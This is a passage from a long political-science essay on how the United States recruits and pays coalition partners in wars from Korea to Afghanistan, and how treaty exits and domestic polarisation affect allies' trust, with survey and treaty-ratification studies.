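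Governments may also start the bargaining themselves. Colombia's president, a passionate anticommunist, wanted to fight in Korea but could not afford a ground force until Washington agreed to contribute $500,000 a month. Ethiopia offered about 1,270 troops if the United States also equipped several divisions that would stay in Ethiopia. In 1951, South Africa threatened to withdraw its forces from Korea unless it got new jet aircraft. The Truman administration then sold it aircraft for $5,447 each that normally cost $58,000, and began to shield it from criticism of apartheid at the United Nations.

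A pivotal state is at a disadvantage in bargaining because its public appeals show how badly it wants partners, while the partners can conceal how little they would accept. Even a dependent ally can use this to win concessions. When the Bush administration asked South Korea for a substantial force in Iraq, President Roh Moo-hyun replied that he could send one only if Washington changed its position in the talks on North Korea's nuclear programme, and according to Henke, he essentially got what he asked for.

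Both sides usually hide these deals. The paying state wants its coalition to look like real international support, and the recipient does not want its voters to think it has hired out its army. During the Vietnam War the United States insisted on secrecy, and South Korea's president, Park Chung-hee, told the public that his troops were repaying American help in the Korean War and resisting communism in Asia. Leaks occasionally show what governments asked for. A confidential memo from the Polish embassy in Washington, leaked in July 2004, listed the favours Poland expected for its role in Iraq, including more Fulbright grants for Polish scholars, help with six transport aircraft and an end to visa requirements for Poles.

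Secrecy makes the payments hard to count, and Henke describes her conclusions about recent wars as more tentative than those about Korea, Vietnam and the Gulf. But the secrecy is also evidence that public opinion matters, because neither government would have much reason to hide the payments if voters did not care why their soldiers were going abroad.

The table compares five coalitions. The troop-contributor counts and payments are Henke's.

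| War | States with forces besides the US | Security Council approval | Payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korea, 1950–53 | 16 | Yes | Transport, equipment and supplies for those that needed them, plus side deals |
| Vietnam | 6 | No | About $1 billion in pay and allowances to South Korea, 1965–70, and yearly sums to Thailand and the Philippines |
| Gulf, 1990–91 | 29 | Yes | More than $16 billion, largely from other donors |
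| Iraq, 2003–11 | 38 | Not for the invasion, but for the later multinational force | About $1.5 billion in reimbursements, 2003–06 |
| Afghanistan, at the 2011 peak | 46 | Yes | About $9.4 billion, 2010–15 |

The number of coalition members does not closely track the money or the approval. More countries contributed to the Iraq War than to the Gulf War, although many joined after the invasion and sent very few soldiers. Egypt sent 33,600 troops to the Gulf, while Poland, which led a multinational division in Iraq, had about 2,500 there.

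### Did the United States buy its Iraq coalition?

Newnham (2008), in *Coalition of the bribed and bullied*, examined the accusation that allies joined the 2003 Iraq War coalition for reward or out of fear. He found that the Bush administration offered aid and access to the American market, threatened economic sanctions, and often succeeded.

Bulgaria is one of the better examples of economic benefits accompanying an ally's support. Its government had lobbied for years for the United States to classify it as a market economy. Time's *Horse Trading on Iraq* reported that Commerce Secretary Donald Evans announced the new status on a tour to thank eastern European governments for their support. The announcement came on 28 February 2003, three weeks before the invasion of Iraq. Romania received the same status at about the same time. Dawn reported that, while Chile's free-trade agreement was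 pending in Congress, a senior Republican congressman had written to Chile's president urging him to support the American position at the United Nations.

Examples like these show that the United States made offers, but not how many governments would have refused without them. Bulgaria, for instance, also wanted to join NATO. To separate such motives, *Buying Friends* (Riegler, Lis and Hisarciklilar, 2017) compares 115 countries from 2003 to 2009, 30 of which sent troops to Iraq. It measures each country's trade with the United States, American investment in the country, and American military and economic aid, all relative to the size of the country's economy. For each measure, it uses the level in 2001, before preparations for the war could have affected it, and the change since then. The change stands in for any benefits the government expected in return for joining.

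Only trade had the expected effect. Countries whose trade with the United States grew more after 2001 were more likely to have troops in Iraq. Neither American investment nor military aid had a detectable effect, and countries whose economic aid grew more were less likely to take part, perhaps because African countries received much of that aid and sent no troops. Former membership of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, predicted participation far better than any of the economic measures. Riegler and colleagues attribute this to fear of Russia and a wish to align with the West.

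The test counts against the bribery thesis but does not refute it. The one positive result may reverse cause and effect, because joining the coalition can itself increase a country's trade. The level of trade before the war had a much weaker effect, and Canada and Mexico, two of the countries most dependent on the American market, stayed out. But the data omit nine coalition members, including Georgia, which received about $125 million from the United States to train and equip its troops. Aid statistics may also miss many of the rewards that Henke and Newnham describe, such as a change in a country's trade classification, which costs American taxpayers nothing and appears in no aid budget.

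Turkey is the most instructive case because the United States tried to pay it twice. In 1990–91, the United States wanted Turkey to stop Iraqi oil exports through its territory and open its bases and airspace to coalition aircraft. According to Henke, it offered $8.3 billion in direct aid, $8 billion in military equipment, free oil from the Gulf states and better terms for Turkish textiles. Turkey agreed. In 2003, the Bush administration wanted to send about 60,000 troops across Turkey into northern Iraq. It offered either a $4 billion grant or a large loan. It also offered trade concessions and about $4 billion more in military aid, base improvements, purchases and oil, but Turkey's parliament rejected the request.

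The second offer was smaller and the request larger, so the comparison is imperfect. But billions of dollars were not enough to win a majority when members of parliament had to vote in public on a war that most of their constituents opposed. The grant would have gone to the state, while each member would have faced the voters' anger personally. Opposition reduced what Turkey was willing to do but did not end the bargaining. After the vote, Turkey agreed to a much smaller role, for which the United States offered $8.5 billion in loans.

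Washington also used threats. Asia Times' *Coercion all in the name of democracy* (2003) quoted a study critical of the Iraq war on Yemen's 1990 vote in the Security Council against the use of force. After the vote, an American diplomat told Yemen's ambassador that it would be "the most expensive no vote you ever cast", and three days later the United States cut off aid to Yemen. This example might frighten other poor countries, but Chile and Mexico, which both had seats on the Council in 2003, would not support a resolution authorising the war. Both relied heavily on American trade, and the United States took 80 percent of Mexico's exports.

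### "More Flags" in Vietnam

In April 1964 President Lyndon Johnson began a campaign called More Flags to bring other countries into the Vietnam War. He first asked for doctors, engineers and other non-combat help, and from the spring of 1965 for combat troops. According to Henke, Johnson had two motives. He wanted to show that the war had international support, and particularly to avoid the appearance of a "white man's club" fighting in Asia. He also wanted to calm Congress about the cost. An American soldier in Vietnam cost about $13,000 a year, while the United States could support a South Korean one for $5,000 to $7,800.

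Only six countries joined the coalition. Australia and New Zealand asked for no payment. Both had signed a defence treaty with the United States in 1951 and wanted it to stay involved in their region. The other participants received a lot in return. Thailand got roughly $50 million a year for about 10,000 troops, or $5,000 per man, and the Philippines got $9.13 million for an engineering unit of about 2,000. Both also received American military equipment and economic aid. South Korea received money and a promise that the United States would not reduce its forces in Korea without first consulting the South Korean government. That promise may have mattered as much as the money because South Korea faced a threat from North Korea.

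No European member of NATO sent combat troops to Vietnam, although the United States was broadly popular in western Europe at the time and most governments there relied on it for protection. Britain's prime minister, Harold Wilson, turned down repeated requests from President Johnson. West Germany sent a hospital ship. Frederick Flott, a senior American diplomat in Saigon, recalled that allies "didn't quite see the urgency" of the war as Washington did.

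Vietnam is therefore evidence that popularity is not enough to bring allies in. Western European publics could like the United States and still see no reason to fight in Indochina, and their governments agreed. The governments that did send troops were mostly in Asia and the Pacific, and they had communist neighbours or relied closely on American forces. They had much to gain from joining even before any payment, and the payment covered the cost.

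### United Nations approval and the Gulf coalition

Approval by an international body might change an ally's decision even if the great power's reputation stays the same. Voters learn from it that other governments have examined and accepted the case for action, so a leader can claim to be supporting the United Nations and not just the United States.

After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the administration of George H. W. Bush sought both a Security Council resolution and the widest possible coalition. Much of its reasoning concerned American politics. Many members of Congress doubted that the country could win or afford another war. Secretary of State James Baker later said, "We got around the Congress politically by going to the UN". To answer the objection about cost, he collected money from other governments, which he called "doing the tin cup".

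The collection raised more than $54 billion. Some of it covered American expenses, and more than $16 billion went to other coalition members. Kuwait and Saudi Arabia, which the war protected directly, were among the main donors, but so were Germany and Japan. Japan pledged about $13 billion. Both countries imported oil and depended on American protection, and both faced strong public and constitutional resistance to sending soldiers abroad. Japan's government proposed a law in autumn 1990 to let it send personnel for non-combat work, but had to abandon the bill. In Germany, hundreds of thousands of people marched against the war in January 1991.

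These payments are a clear example of governments choosing a form of participation their publics would tolerate. They were expensive for taxpayers but put no soldiers at risk, and they satisfied Washington well enough to avoid a serious break. A study that counted only troops would classify Germany and Japan as having refused to take part.

It is harder to say how much the Security Council's approval contributed, because the case for war was much more disputed in 2003 than in 1990. In 1990 the Council approved the use of force and foreign donors paid much of the bill, while in 2003 it did not approve the invasion and the United States paid its partners' expenses itself. That fits the idea that approval makes allies cheaper to recruit. But in 1990 Iraq had conquered a neighbour and threatened a large part of the world's oil supply, so the donors had strong reasons to help anyway. In 2003 the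 dispute over the American case for war helps to explain both the missing resolution and the allies' reluctance.

A great power can also win approval with money and other favors. Baker said that winning support for the Gulf War had involved "cajoling, extracting, threatening and occasionally buying votes", according to The Nation's *Buying a Coalition*. According to the study that Asia Times quoted, China received renewed development aid and a diplomatic rehabilitation after the Tiananmen Square killings in return for not vetoing the resolution. The United States also wrote off $7.1 billion of Egyptian debt, and Syria received about $2.2 billion and a relaxation of American sanctions.

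Even so, American officials valued approval enough to spend money on it. Dean Acheson, the secretary of state who assembled the Korean War coalition, doubted that its members would give much effective military help. He wanted them there to prove, above all to the Soviet Union, that American policy had wide support, and he hoped a broad coalition would weaken isolationist feeling at home. Polls before the Iraq war consistently found Americans much more willing to fight with international support than without it. A coalition is thus meant partly to persuade the leading state's own voters, so its government will sometimes pay for partners it does not need on the battlefield.

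### Party agreement and the war in Afghanistan

Afghanistan is the best case for the view that public opinion hardly matters. Most NATO governments kept troops there for a decade or more while their voters turned against the war. Kreps's *Elite Consensus as a Determinant of Alliance Cohesion* (2010) attributes this to agreement among political parties. The main parties in each country had a common interest in supporting NATO, and most of them had approved the mission while in office. None could easily attack it in an election campaign, so voters who disliked the war had no major party to vote for. Saideman (2015), a political scientist who has studied the alliance's conduct in Afghanistan, summarises her argument this way.

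*Endgame for the West in Afghanistan* reports that public support for the war in Afghanistan fell steeply in the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, France and Germany. In the United States, it fell from as high as 91 percent in early 2002 to about 50 to 60 percent in 2008. Dutch voters were doubtful even before their country's largest deployment. In February 2006, when 45 percent of the public opposed the mission and 33 percent favoured it, the lower house of the Dutch parliament voted 127 to 23 to send troops to the southern province of Uruzgan.

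Saideman notes that nearly every ally stayed in Afghanistan until 2013 or 2014, with Canada and the Netherlands the notable exceptions, even though a Carnegie Endowment (2008) analysis had warned that public opinion seriously threatened Europe's ability to stay long term. The analysis pointed to Italy, where a vote on renewing the mission in February 2007 had briefly brought down the government.

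A government could remain in the coalition, though, without doing everything the Americans wanted. Auerswald and Saideman (2014) explain in *NATO at War* that members could stay out of an operation, choose what to contribute, or attach "caveats", which are national restrictions on what their troops may do. Germany, for example, kept its forces in the relatively quiet north. If voters could not get the troops home, they might still have influenced how much danger the troops faced.

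In 2015, Saideman and the Canadian political scientist Roland Paris disagreed over whether public support for the mission affected a country's willingness to fight. Saideman judged willingness by whether a country's troops could serve in the dangerous south or east and take part in offensive operations, and he found no correlation with public support. Paris combined two other measures, the number of troops as a share of the country's armed forces and the number of deaths relative to its population. He then compared this combined measure with public support, rating each as high or low. In most countries both were high or both were low, as one would expect if opinion mattered. Britain and Poland were the exceptions.

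Paris's result depends on his choice to count public support above 40 percent as high. Saideman pointed out that nearly every country would count as supportive if the line were 35 percent, and Canada would no longer fit the pattern if it were 45. Paris's measures also make countries with small armies look more committed. Saideman's own comparison, like Paris's, covers few countries, so the absence of a correlation proves little by itself. His stronger evidence is that most countries loosened their restrictions as the war went on and public support fell. If public opinion had strongly constrained governments, they should have tightened them. Germany allowed its troops to take part in offensive operations in 2009, and France became much more willing to fight after Nicolas Sarkozy, a NATO enthusiast, succeeded Jacques Chirac as president in 2007.

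The Dutch withdrawal from Uruzgan, in Afghanistan, shows that an ally can pull out when its parties stop agreeing. The Netherlands first committed to two years there, then extended the mission to 2010. About two dozen Dutch soldiers had died, but by most accounts the mission had gone well, as Voeten (2010) observed in *The Limits of Presidential Appeal*. In early 2010 NATO asked for another extension. Prime Minister Jan Peter Balkenende wanted to keep the troops there, but his coalition partners in the Labour Party held him to the promise to leave. The government fell on 20 February after sixteen hours of talks, less than three months after President Barack Obama had appealed to allies for more troops, as Time noted.

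Obama was far more popular in western Europe than George W. Bush had been. Yet the allies extended and deepened their part in the Afghan war under Bush, and the Netherlands, one of the most active, left while Obama was president. However, the polls on Afghanistan measured support for the mission, and a voter could admire Obama and still want Dutch soldiers home.

Bruxelles2 (2010) called the collapse of the Dutch government a serious warning to other European governments that relied on unstable coalitions. But World Politics Review's *The Netherlands and Afghanistan* reported that no wave of withdrawals followed. The Dutch soon returned to Afghanistan with a police training mission in the north, largely because their leaders were attached to NATO. American money may have helped keep other countries in the coalition. The United States subsidised most of the eastern European countries that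 took part, and one stated purpose was to offset political pressure to withdraw.

Kreps's argument is partly compatible with the findings on Iraq. Goldsmith and Horiuchi held that opinion matters when an issue is salient, and party agreement can keep an issue from becoming salient. Chancellor Schröder made Iraq an issue in Germany's 2002 election, while the main German parties had little to gain from doing the same with Afghanistan. Opinion was unfavourable in both cases, but voters had a way to act on it only in the case of Iraq.

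### Joining against American wishes

The United States wanted its allies to stay out of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, the reverse of the usual situation. China proposed the bank in 2013 to finance roads, power stations and other projects in Asia, with planned capital of $100 billion. The Obama administration questioned whether it would meet international standards for lending and environmental protection, and pressed allies not to join. In March 2015 Britain announced that it would join, and Germany, France and Italy followed within days. Australia and South Korea were also among the 57 founding members. Japan and Canada stayed out with the United States at the founding, though Canada joined later.

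Popularity cannot explain why European governments joined the China-led Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank. People in the main European member countries viewed the United States more favourably than China, and Obama was still well liked there. Their governments wanted a share of new construction contracts, good relations with China as a major trading partner, and some say over the bank's rules. Joining cost them little, since they had to pay in only a fifth of their subscribed capital at the start. It also carried little political risk because few voters had heard of the bank. Washington offered them nothing to stay out and threatened no serious penalty if they joined.

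Congress also weakened the American position. In 2010 governments had agreed to give China and other rising economies more votes in the International Monetary Fund, but Congress did not approve the change until December 2015. Allies that might have preferred to reform the existing institutions could see that the United States was unable to deliver its part of the reform. Few of them, however, would have concluded from the delay that they could no longer trust the United States to defend them.

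### When standing is outweighed

Each of these influences changes a different term in the rule for joining. A payment adds to T. Agreement among the main parties lowers s, because voters hear less about the decision and have fewer ways to punish it. International approval lowers D, because a leader can cite it instead of loyalty to an unpopular power. A shared threat raises B, as it did for South Korea in the 1960s and for eastern Europe in 2003. Any of these can make up for poor standing, and when several work together, as in Afghanistan, the list of members may barely reflect opinion of the leading state.

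A great power's poor public standing may still raise the price of allies' participation, since doubtful allies should ask for more, but Henke's figures do not allow a simple test of this. Reimbursements averaged about $17,000 per foreign soldier per year in Iraq and about $85,000 in Afghanistan, even though the war in Afghanistan had far wider international support. The Afghan payments come from the later, more dangerous years of a long war, when partners were tired and the United States badly wanted them to stay. Nobody has compared payments across these wars while holding danger, equipment and partners' wealth constant, as a fair test would require.

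Payment also works less well for commitments that are hard to observe. The paying state can see whether a contingent has arrived but not how hard it tries, and may need the partner too much to punish it. Poland reportedly lost interest in Iraq once its companies failed to get the reconstruction contracts they had expected and Washington kept the visa requirement for Poles. An ally that joined for a reward has a reason to do the minimum and to reconsider when the reward stops, so it needs more monitoring than one that shares the agreement's purpose.

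Standing has its clearest effects when a government must decide publicly. Turkey's parliament had to vote in 2003, and Balkenende had to get a new extension through a divided cabinet. Where leaders could act quietly, hostile opinion more often changed how they helped. King Hussein of Jordan risked an uprising if he openly joined the coalition against Iraq in 1990, so he stayed out but received roughly $1 billion for what Henke calls his "implicit cooperation".

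## Do broken commitments and divisions at home cost a leading state its partners?

The surveys behind the Iraq studies measured America's popularity. Turks who thought American policy was harmful in 2003 could still have believed that the United States would keep its promises. A war coalition gave them little reason to consider whether it would, since an ally can bring its soldiers home if the promises are broken. Reliability and domestic standing matter more for an agreement that has to last for decades.

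American governments have given their partners many occasions to reconsider cooperating with them. Heinkelmann-Wild (2021), in *After Exit*, counted 115 cases between 1945 and 2020 in which the United States left a multilateral institution or ended its commitment to one. The count is broad and includes cutting off money to a UN agency and President George W. Bush's rejection of the Kyoto Protocol on climate change in 2001.

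### Who pulls back after a state leaves a treaty

Leaving a treaty should make every other state warier of the one that left if governments judge one another by their records. If treaties merely reflect interests and power, cooperation should decline before the exit, as interests drift apart, and the exit itself should have no effect. Schmidt (2023), in *Damaged Relations*, proposed that states learn mainly from their own dealings with one another. On this view, leaving damages relations with the treaty's other members, who have to defend the treaty in public and bear the consequences of the breach, but not with outsiders.

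To test these ideas, Schmidt collected the multilateral treaties from 1945 to 2010 in the United Nations Treaty Series, the UN's public register. The 2,579 treaties drew 74,255 ratifications. There were only 572 cases in which a state left while the others stayed bound. Schmidt focused on the 222 that were the first exit from their treaty, because later exits might be reactions to earlier ones.

For each year around an exit, he counted how many of the treaties the departing state had already joined were ratified by each other state. In 1975, for example, Canada ratified four treaties that the United States had already joined, so its score towards the United States that year was four. A fall in these scores after an exit could have many causes, such as a general lull in treaty-making. To account for this, a difference-in-differences design takes the change among the states affected by the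 exit, which are the other members of the abandoned treaty, and subtracts the change among similar states that were not members.

Schmidt illustrates the method with an imaginary case. Two members join an average of 1.5 treaties with the departing state before the exit and 0.5 afterwards, a fall of 1. Four non-members go from an average of 1 to 0.5, a fall of 0.5. The estimated effect of the exit is the extra fall of 0.5 among the members.

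The subtraction is valid only if both groups would have followed the same path without the exit. To make that more plausible, Schmidt matched each member with non-members that resembled it in trade with the departing state, level of democracy, national power and treaty-making over the previous four years. The matched groups moved in parallel before the exits. He also reran the analysis as if each exit had happened two years earlier and found no drop, which suggests that relations were not already deteriorating.

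In the seven years after a state left a treaty, the remaining members ratified 7.9 percent fewer treaties with it, relative to non-members. The gap was 5.3 percent after one year and reached 9.8 percent after four. An average treaty has about 25 members, which would normally produce about 368 such ratifications over seven years. The estimate implies 339, a modest loss that leaves the departing state with more than nine in ten of the ratifications it could have expected.

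Only the treaty's other members, to which the state had made its promise, changed their behaviour after it left, although every government could see it leave. This is Schmidt's main evidence against a general reputation for unreliability. He points to the American exit in 2018 from the Iran nuclear deal, under which Iran had accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The other parties said they were disappointed, and Iran's president said the exit had destroyed mutual trust. Japan and Australia, which were not parties, responded mildly. Australia's prime minister expressed regret but noted that President Trump had long promised to leave.

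This is limited reassurance for the United States, because its allies belong to many of the treaties it leaves. Almost every country belongs to the World Health Organization (WHO) and the Paris climate agreement, so any damage to relations with their members affects relations with nearly all countries.

The damage can also spread to other subjects. Schmidt separated economic and security treaties, where an exit directly hurts the remaining members, from environmental and human rights treaties, where the harm is more diffuse or falls mostly inside the departing state. After exits of either kind, members signed fewer treaties with the departing state on similar subjects, but economic and security exits had a much larger effect on cooperation in other fields. An ally that has lost money or protection through a broken trade or defence commitment may therefore be less willing to sign an unrelated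 agreement.

That finding is less certain than the main one. The spillover shrank when Schmidt left out treaties that belonged to both categories, and only nine of the 222 exits were from security treaties. The evidence that salience matters is stronger. Members reacted more strongly when the departing state was a major power, when the treaty had at least 20 members, and when the state was leaving the charter of an international organisation.

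The data have gaps that matter for AI. Schmidt counted ratifying a trivial treaty the same as ratifying a demanding one. The register also doesn't show when states quietly stop complying, and it leaves out all informal agreements, such as a joint declaration on supply chains.

### France and NATO in 1966

Few of the exits were from security treaties, so Schmidt examined one closely. In March 1966 President Charles de Gaulle announced that France would withdraw from NATO's status of forces agreement, which governed allied troops stationed in one another's countries. France remained in the alliance, but American troops had to leave the country.

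American and West German officials reacted strongly to de Gaulle's decision, although he had made no secret of his intentions and NATO had started preparing the year before. President Lyndon Johnson ordered his officials to avoid recriminations and reprisals. But when de Gaulle told Secretary of State Dean Rusk that American troops must go, Rusk asked, "Does that include the dead Americans in military cemeteries as well?" American and West German officials sought tougher concessions from France in the negotiations that followed, even though this put military cooperation at risk.

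Governments outside the alliance behaved differently. Schmidt searched The Japan Times for March and April 1966 and found 46 articles that mentioned France and NATO, 20 of them on the front page, but no statement on the crisis by a Japanese official. The Soviet ambassador in Paris said his country would be happy to sign an alliance or non-aggression treaty with France. The Soviet Union apparently still saw France as a desirable partner even though France had just walked out on its allies. That does not prove the Soviet Union thought France reliable, since it had an obvious interest in dividing NATO.

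From 1966, NATO members joined fewer multilateral treaties with France than comparable non-members did. The gap lasted until de Gaulle's death in 1970 and had closed by 1972. This suggests that partners may blame a leader and forgive the country once he has gone. However, Schmidt found that across all his cases the effect was about the same whether or not the departing state changed its leader, so the French recovery may be unusual. A future American president who wants to restore trust cannot assume that a change of leader will be enough.

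### When the parties undo each other's agreements

The political scientist Kenneth Schultz argued in *The Perils of Polarization for U.S. Foreign Policy* that partners can forgive one leader more easily than they can plan around two parties that reverse each other's decisions. According to the Niskanen Center's summary, polarisation makes it harder to win bipartisan support for treaties and to agree on the lessons of past failures. It also makes it harder to make commitments to allies and adversaries, because policy swings so far when a new party takes office. In a 2020 essay for the Carnegie Endowment, a former American diplomat complained that American commitments "expire at the end of each administration".

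The risk that a new president will leave an agreement compounds with each election. Suppose a twenty-year agreement has to survive four presidential elections after the term in which it begins. If only one party supports it, and each election has a 50 percent chance of producing a president who leaves, it has about a 6 percent chance of lasting. If both parties support it, and each new president has a 95 percent chance of staying, it has about an 81 percent chance. These numbers are invented, but an ally weighing an irreversible concession has to make a similar guess.

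Opinion on four American exits under Trump divided along party lines. Riehl, in *Polarization, the Open Skies Treaty, and the Future of U.S. Treaty Commitments*, gives these figures:

| Agreement | How the United States had joined | Republicans for leaving | Democrats against leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris climate agreement | Decision by the president | 67% | 80% |
| Iran nuclear deal | Political commitment by the president | 51% | 84% |
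| INF Treaty, banning intermediate-range missiles | Treaty with Senate consent | 73% | 74% |
| Open Skies Treaty, allowing unarmed surveillance flights | Treaty with Senate consent | 67.7% | 74.5% |

The Open Skies figures are a rougher guide to public opinion than a national poll because they come from an online panel of 1,026 Americans in July 2020, most of whom had first read arguments for or against leaving the treaty. Few respondents are likely to have had a settled view of surveillance flights, and many probably took their cue from the president or his opponents.

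Leaving an agreement can itself widen the division at home. The political scientists Sabrina Arias and Lotem Bassan-Nygate surveyed Americans before Trump's second withdrawal from the Paris agreement in January 2025 and surveyed some of them again afterwards (*When Trump withdraws from global agreements, will the public follow?*, Good Authority, 2026). Support for the agreement among Republicans was 9.3 percentage points lower the second time. If an exit persuades the president's own voters that the agreement was worthless, a successor who rejoins will find it harder to make the decision last.

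Polarisation only partly explains American exits. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024), in *Public support for withdrawal from international organizations*, find that since 1945 Democratic administrations have withdrawn from formal international organisations seven times and Republican ones six. Jimmy Carter's administration, for example, left the International Labour Organization in 1977. Their count excludes treaties and looser agreements, so it omits all four agreements in the table. In their survey experiments during Trump's first term, Democrats generally opposed leaving organisations and Republicans generally supported it. Yet a large share of the public wanted to stay even in organisations that created difficulties for the United States. An agreement that voters see as flawed may still be safe from withdrawal if no leading politician campaigns against it.

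### Executive agreements and treaties

A president can make an executive agreement without the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty needs. Some executive agreements rest on a law Congress has already passed and others on the president's own powers. The Iran deal was weaker than either kind because it was a set of political commitments that were not legally binding. In *The Unconstrained Presidency*, Goldgeier and Saunders (2018) write that President Barack Obama was concerned in 2015 that he could not get a treaty with Iran past a Republican-controlled Congress. They describe avoiding Congress as a general habit of presidents, who have more reason to do it when members are less willing to support the other party's president.

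A president can usually reverse commitments that a predecessor made without Congress. Trump ended American participation in the Iran deal without a vote in Congress. Obama joined the Paris agreement by executive action in 2016, Trump left it, Joe Biden rejoined on his first day in office, and Trump ordered a second withdrawal on the day he returned. Another government could reasonably expect the American position on climate change to last only one presidential term.

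A treaty is harder to reverse, mainly for political reasons. To get the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, a president normally has to win over many members of the other party, who then have less reason to attack the treaty later. Congress often passes laws to carry out a treaty, and those laws stay in force until Congress repeals them. Most treaties also require notice before a state can leave, which gives partners some time to adjust. This is one reason to look closely at the exit clauses in proposed AI agreements.

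Treaties have less legal protection than the two-thirds rule suggests, because the Constitution does not specify who may end them, and presidents have claimed that power. The Senate approved the INF Treaty in 1988 by 93 votes to 5. Trump withdrew from it in 2019, and from the Open Skies Treaty in 2020, without seeking the Senate's approval. In 2023 Congress passed a law forbidding a president to leave NATO without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress, but it is uncertain whether the courts would enforce it.

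Returning is also easier when the president made the original commitment alone. Biden needed only a signature to rejoin the Paris agreement, but restoring the INF Treaty would require Russia's agreement and probably another two-thirds vote in the Senate. An executive agreement is therefore easier both to leave and to rejoin. That may be acceptable to an ally considering a temporary measure, but it is a poor basis for asking a country to close a factory or give up a technology.

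### A British test of American polarisation

Rachel Myrick, who co-wrote the study of opinion after the fall of Kabul, tested whether reading about partisan divisions in the United States changes how foreign publics see the country. She ran the experiment on 2,008 adults in Britain in October 2018. One group read that Republicans and Democrats increasingly disagree about policy, another read that Americans increasingly dislike members of the other party, and a control group of 843 read neither text. All of them then rated six statements about the United States on a seven-point scale.

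The table gives the results from *The reputational consequences of polarization for American foreign policy* (Myrick, 2022). Three of the statements were critical of the United States. Myrick reversed their scores and the table words them positively, so higher numbers are always better for the United States.

| View of the United States | Control group average | Change after reading about policy disagreement | Change after reading about party dislike |
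|---|---|---|---|
| Would come to Britain's aid | 4.75 | −0.13 | −0.15 |
| Keeps its commitments to foreign countries | 3.24 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| Britain should join it in future agreements | 4.33 | −0.18* | −0.03 |
| Will be a reliable future partner | 3.85 | −0.22* | −0.08 |
| Can be trusted to do what is right | 3.29 | −0.20* | −0.08 |
| Britain should look to it for leadership | 3.10 | −0.17 | 0.01 |

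*Statistically significant at the 5 percent level.*

Reading about policy disagreement between the American parties made Britons 7 percentage points more likely to reject the idea of the United States as a reliable future partner. Reading about Americans' dislike of one another had no significant effect on any answer. Myrick infers that Britons worry more about the disagreement than the dislike because it makes future policy hard to predict.

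She also concludes that polarisation harms future partnerships more than existing commitments. The evidence for this difference is weaker than the significance tests suggest. Support for future agreements fell by 0.18, which is statistically significant, while belief that the United States would come to Britain's aid fell by 0.13, which is not. But each estimate has a margin of error of about 0.17, so the two effects may well be the same size. The control group also already tended to think that the United States did not keep its commitments, which left less room for confidence in those commitments to fall.

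The effects are small, about a tenth to a fifth of a standard deviation, but respondents read only a few sentences about a country on which most Britons already had firm views. Myrick expected larger effects where ties to the United States are weaker. The experiment cannot show that officials think as the public does, or that a slightly less trusting public would stop a government from signing an agreement.

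More recent evidence is similar. Webley-Brown and Sukin (2025) used a survey experiment in several countries to test whether American politics affects belief in American nuclear protection. They found little sign that foreign publics trust one party much more than the other. Their main finding, according to Peace Research Center Prague's *New cross-national survey data*, is that polarisation among the American public lowers trust whichever party controls the White House or Congress. This suggests that allies hoping for a friendlier president would still have reason to worry about that president's successor.

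### The midterm elections of November 2026

The Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026, though Trump remains president until January 2029. Mesa (2026), in *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats*, reports that they took seven Republican seats in the Senate to reach at least 54, and that the Associated Press estimated they would have about 255 of the 435 seats in the House. Euronews' *Midterms* (2026) called this the party's biggest House majority in decades.

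The election result changes which of the president's promises other governments can rely on. American University's *How Does Polarization Impact US Foreign Policy?* (2024) points out that a president needs Congress to fund foreign aid and to put a trade agreement into effect. Side payments of either kind now depend on the Democrats. But the president keeps broad powers over foreign policy, and Gulf News' *Can Democrats actually stop Trump?* expects the new majorities to act mainly through investigations, demands for briefings and scrutiny of military spending. Divided government therefore weakens an offer of aid more than a threat to leave an agreement, because the president can carry out the threat alone.

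The Democrats cannot make commitments in Trump's place either. If every senator voted, a treaty would need 13 Republican votes in addition to all 54 Democratic ones. The Democrats are also well short of the two-thirds in each chamber needed to override a veto, so they could not pass a law forcing Trump to stay in an agreement. An ally that wants an American promise to last beyond 2029 still needs both parties to support it.

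Foreign leaders reacted to the US midterm results with relief and some caution, according to PBS News' *World leaders who sparred with Trump express mix of relief, caution* (2026). Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, hoped the result would focus minds on ending the American war with Iran, which had raised fuel prices. Spain's prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, welcomed it as a vote against Trump's policies, while the Kremlin's spokesman noted that Trump still held office, as Bangladesh Chronicle's *US midterm results* reported. These comments concern what Trump wants, and none claims that he could no longer deliver what he promised, which was the German worry about Reagan's budget in the 1980s. Governments with that doubt would have little reason to announce it, and would be more likely to show it in negotiations by asking the United States to deliver its side first.

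The election might even help some agreements. Democrats are generally more favourable to international organisations, so a deal that both they and Trump supported could pass more easily than before. But a Congress that opposes the president has reasons to deny him a success, and IBTimes UK's *Trump's Iran War, Israel Aid and Russia-Ukraine Strategy Face New Threat* (2026) predicted closer scrutiny of his policies on Iran, Israel, Ukraine and Russia.

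### Do other countries follow the United States out?

The United States formally left the WHO on 22 January 2026. By then, according to Good Authority, the second Trump administration had also withdrawn from the Paris agreement, UNESCO (the UN's educational and cultural agency), the UN Human Rights Council, and dozens of other organisations, agreements and UN bodies. Schmidt's 7.9 percent is an estimate of the average effect of a single exit, based on data that end in 2010, so it is not a reliable guide to the effect of so many exits at once.

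The longer record of withdrawals is more reassuring for international cooperation in general. *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024) examined 532 organisations from 1909 onwards and found that, on average, a member's withdrawal did not make an organisation more likely to die. Even several withdrawals had no strong link with its death. The remaining members often became more united. After Britain voted to leave the European Union, for example, support for the Union rose in other member states.

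Their results are mixed for American exits, because the United States is usually both a founding member and an economically powerful one. The departure of a founding member made an organisation more likely to die, while the departure of an economically powerful member was associated with survival, often because the organisation reformed or the state came back. Survival is also a low standard. They count an organisation as alive if it has at least three members, keeps its secretariat and has held a full meeting within ten years, and some organisations that meet these criteria achieve very little.

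Heinkelmann-Wild studied why some institutions hold up and others decay. Those that hold up tend to have other powerful members willing to lead, or enough authority and staff of their own to carry on. The members of the Paris agreement deepened its provisions after Trump's first withdrawal. UNESCO and the UN agency for Palestinian refugees fell into severe financial difficulty when American funding stopped. The Iran deal did worst. Iran stopped complying, and the United States pressured the remaining parties after leaving. European governments could defend the deal in speeches but not replace the sanctions relief Iran had been promised.

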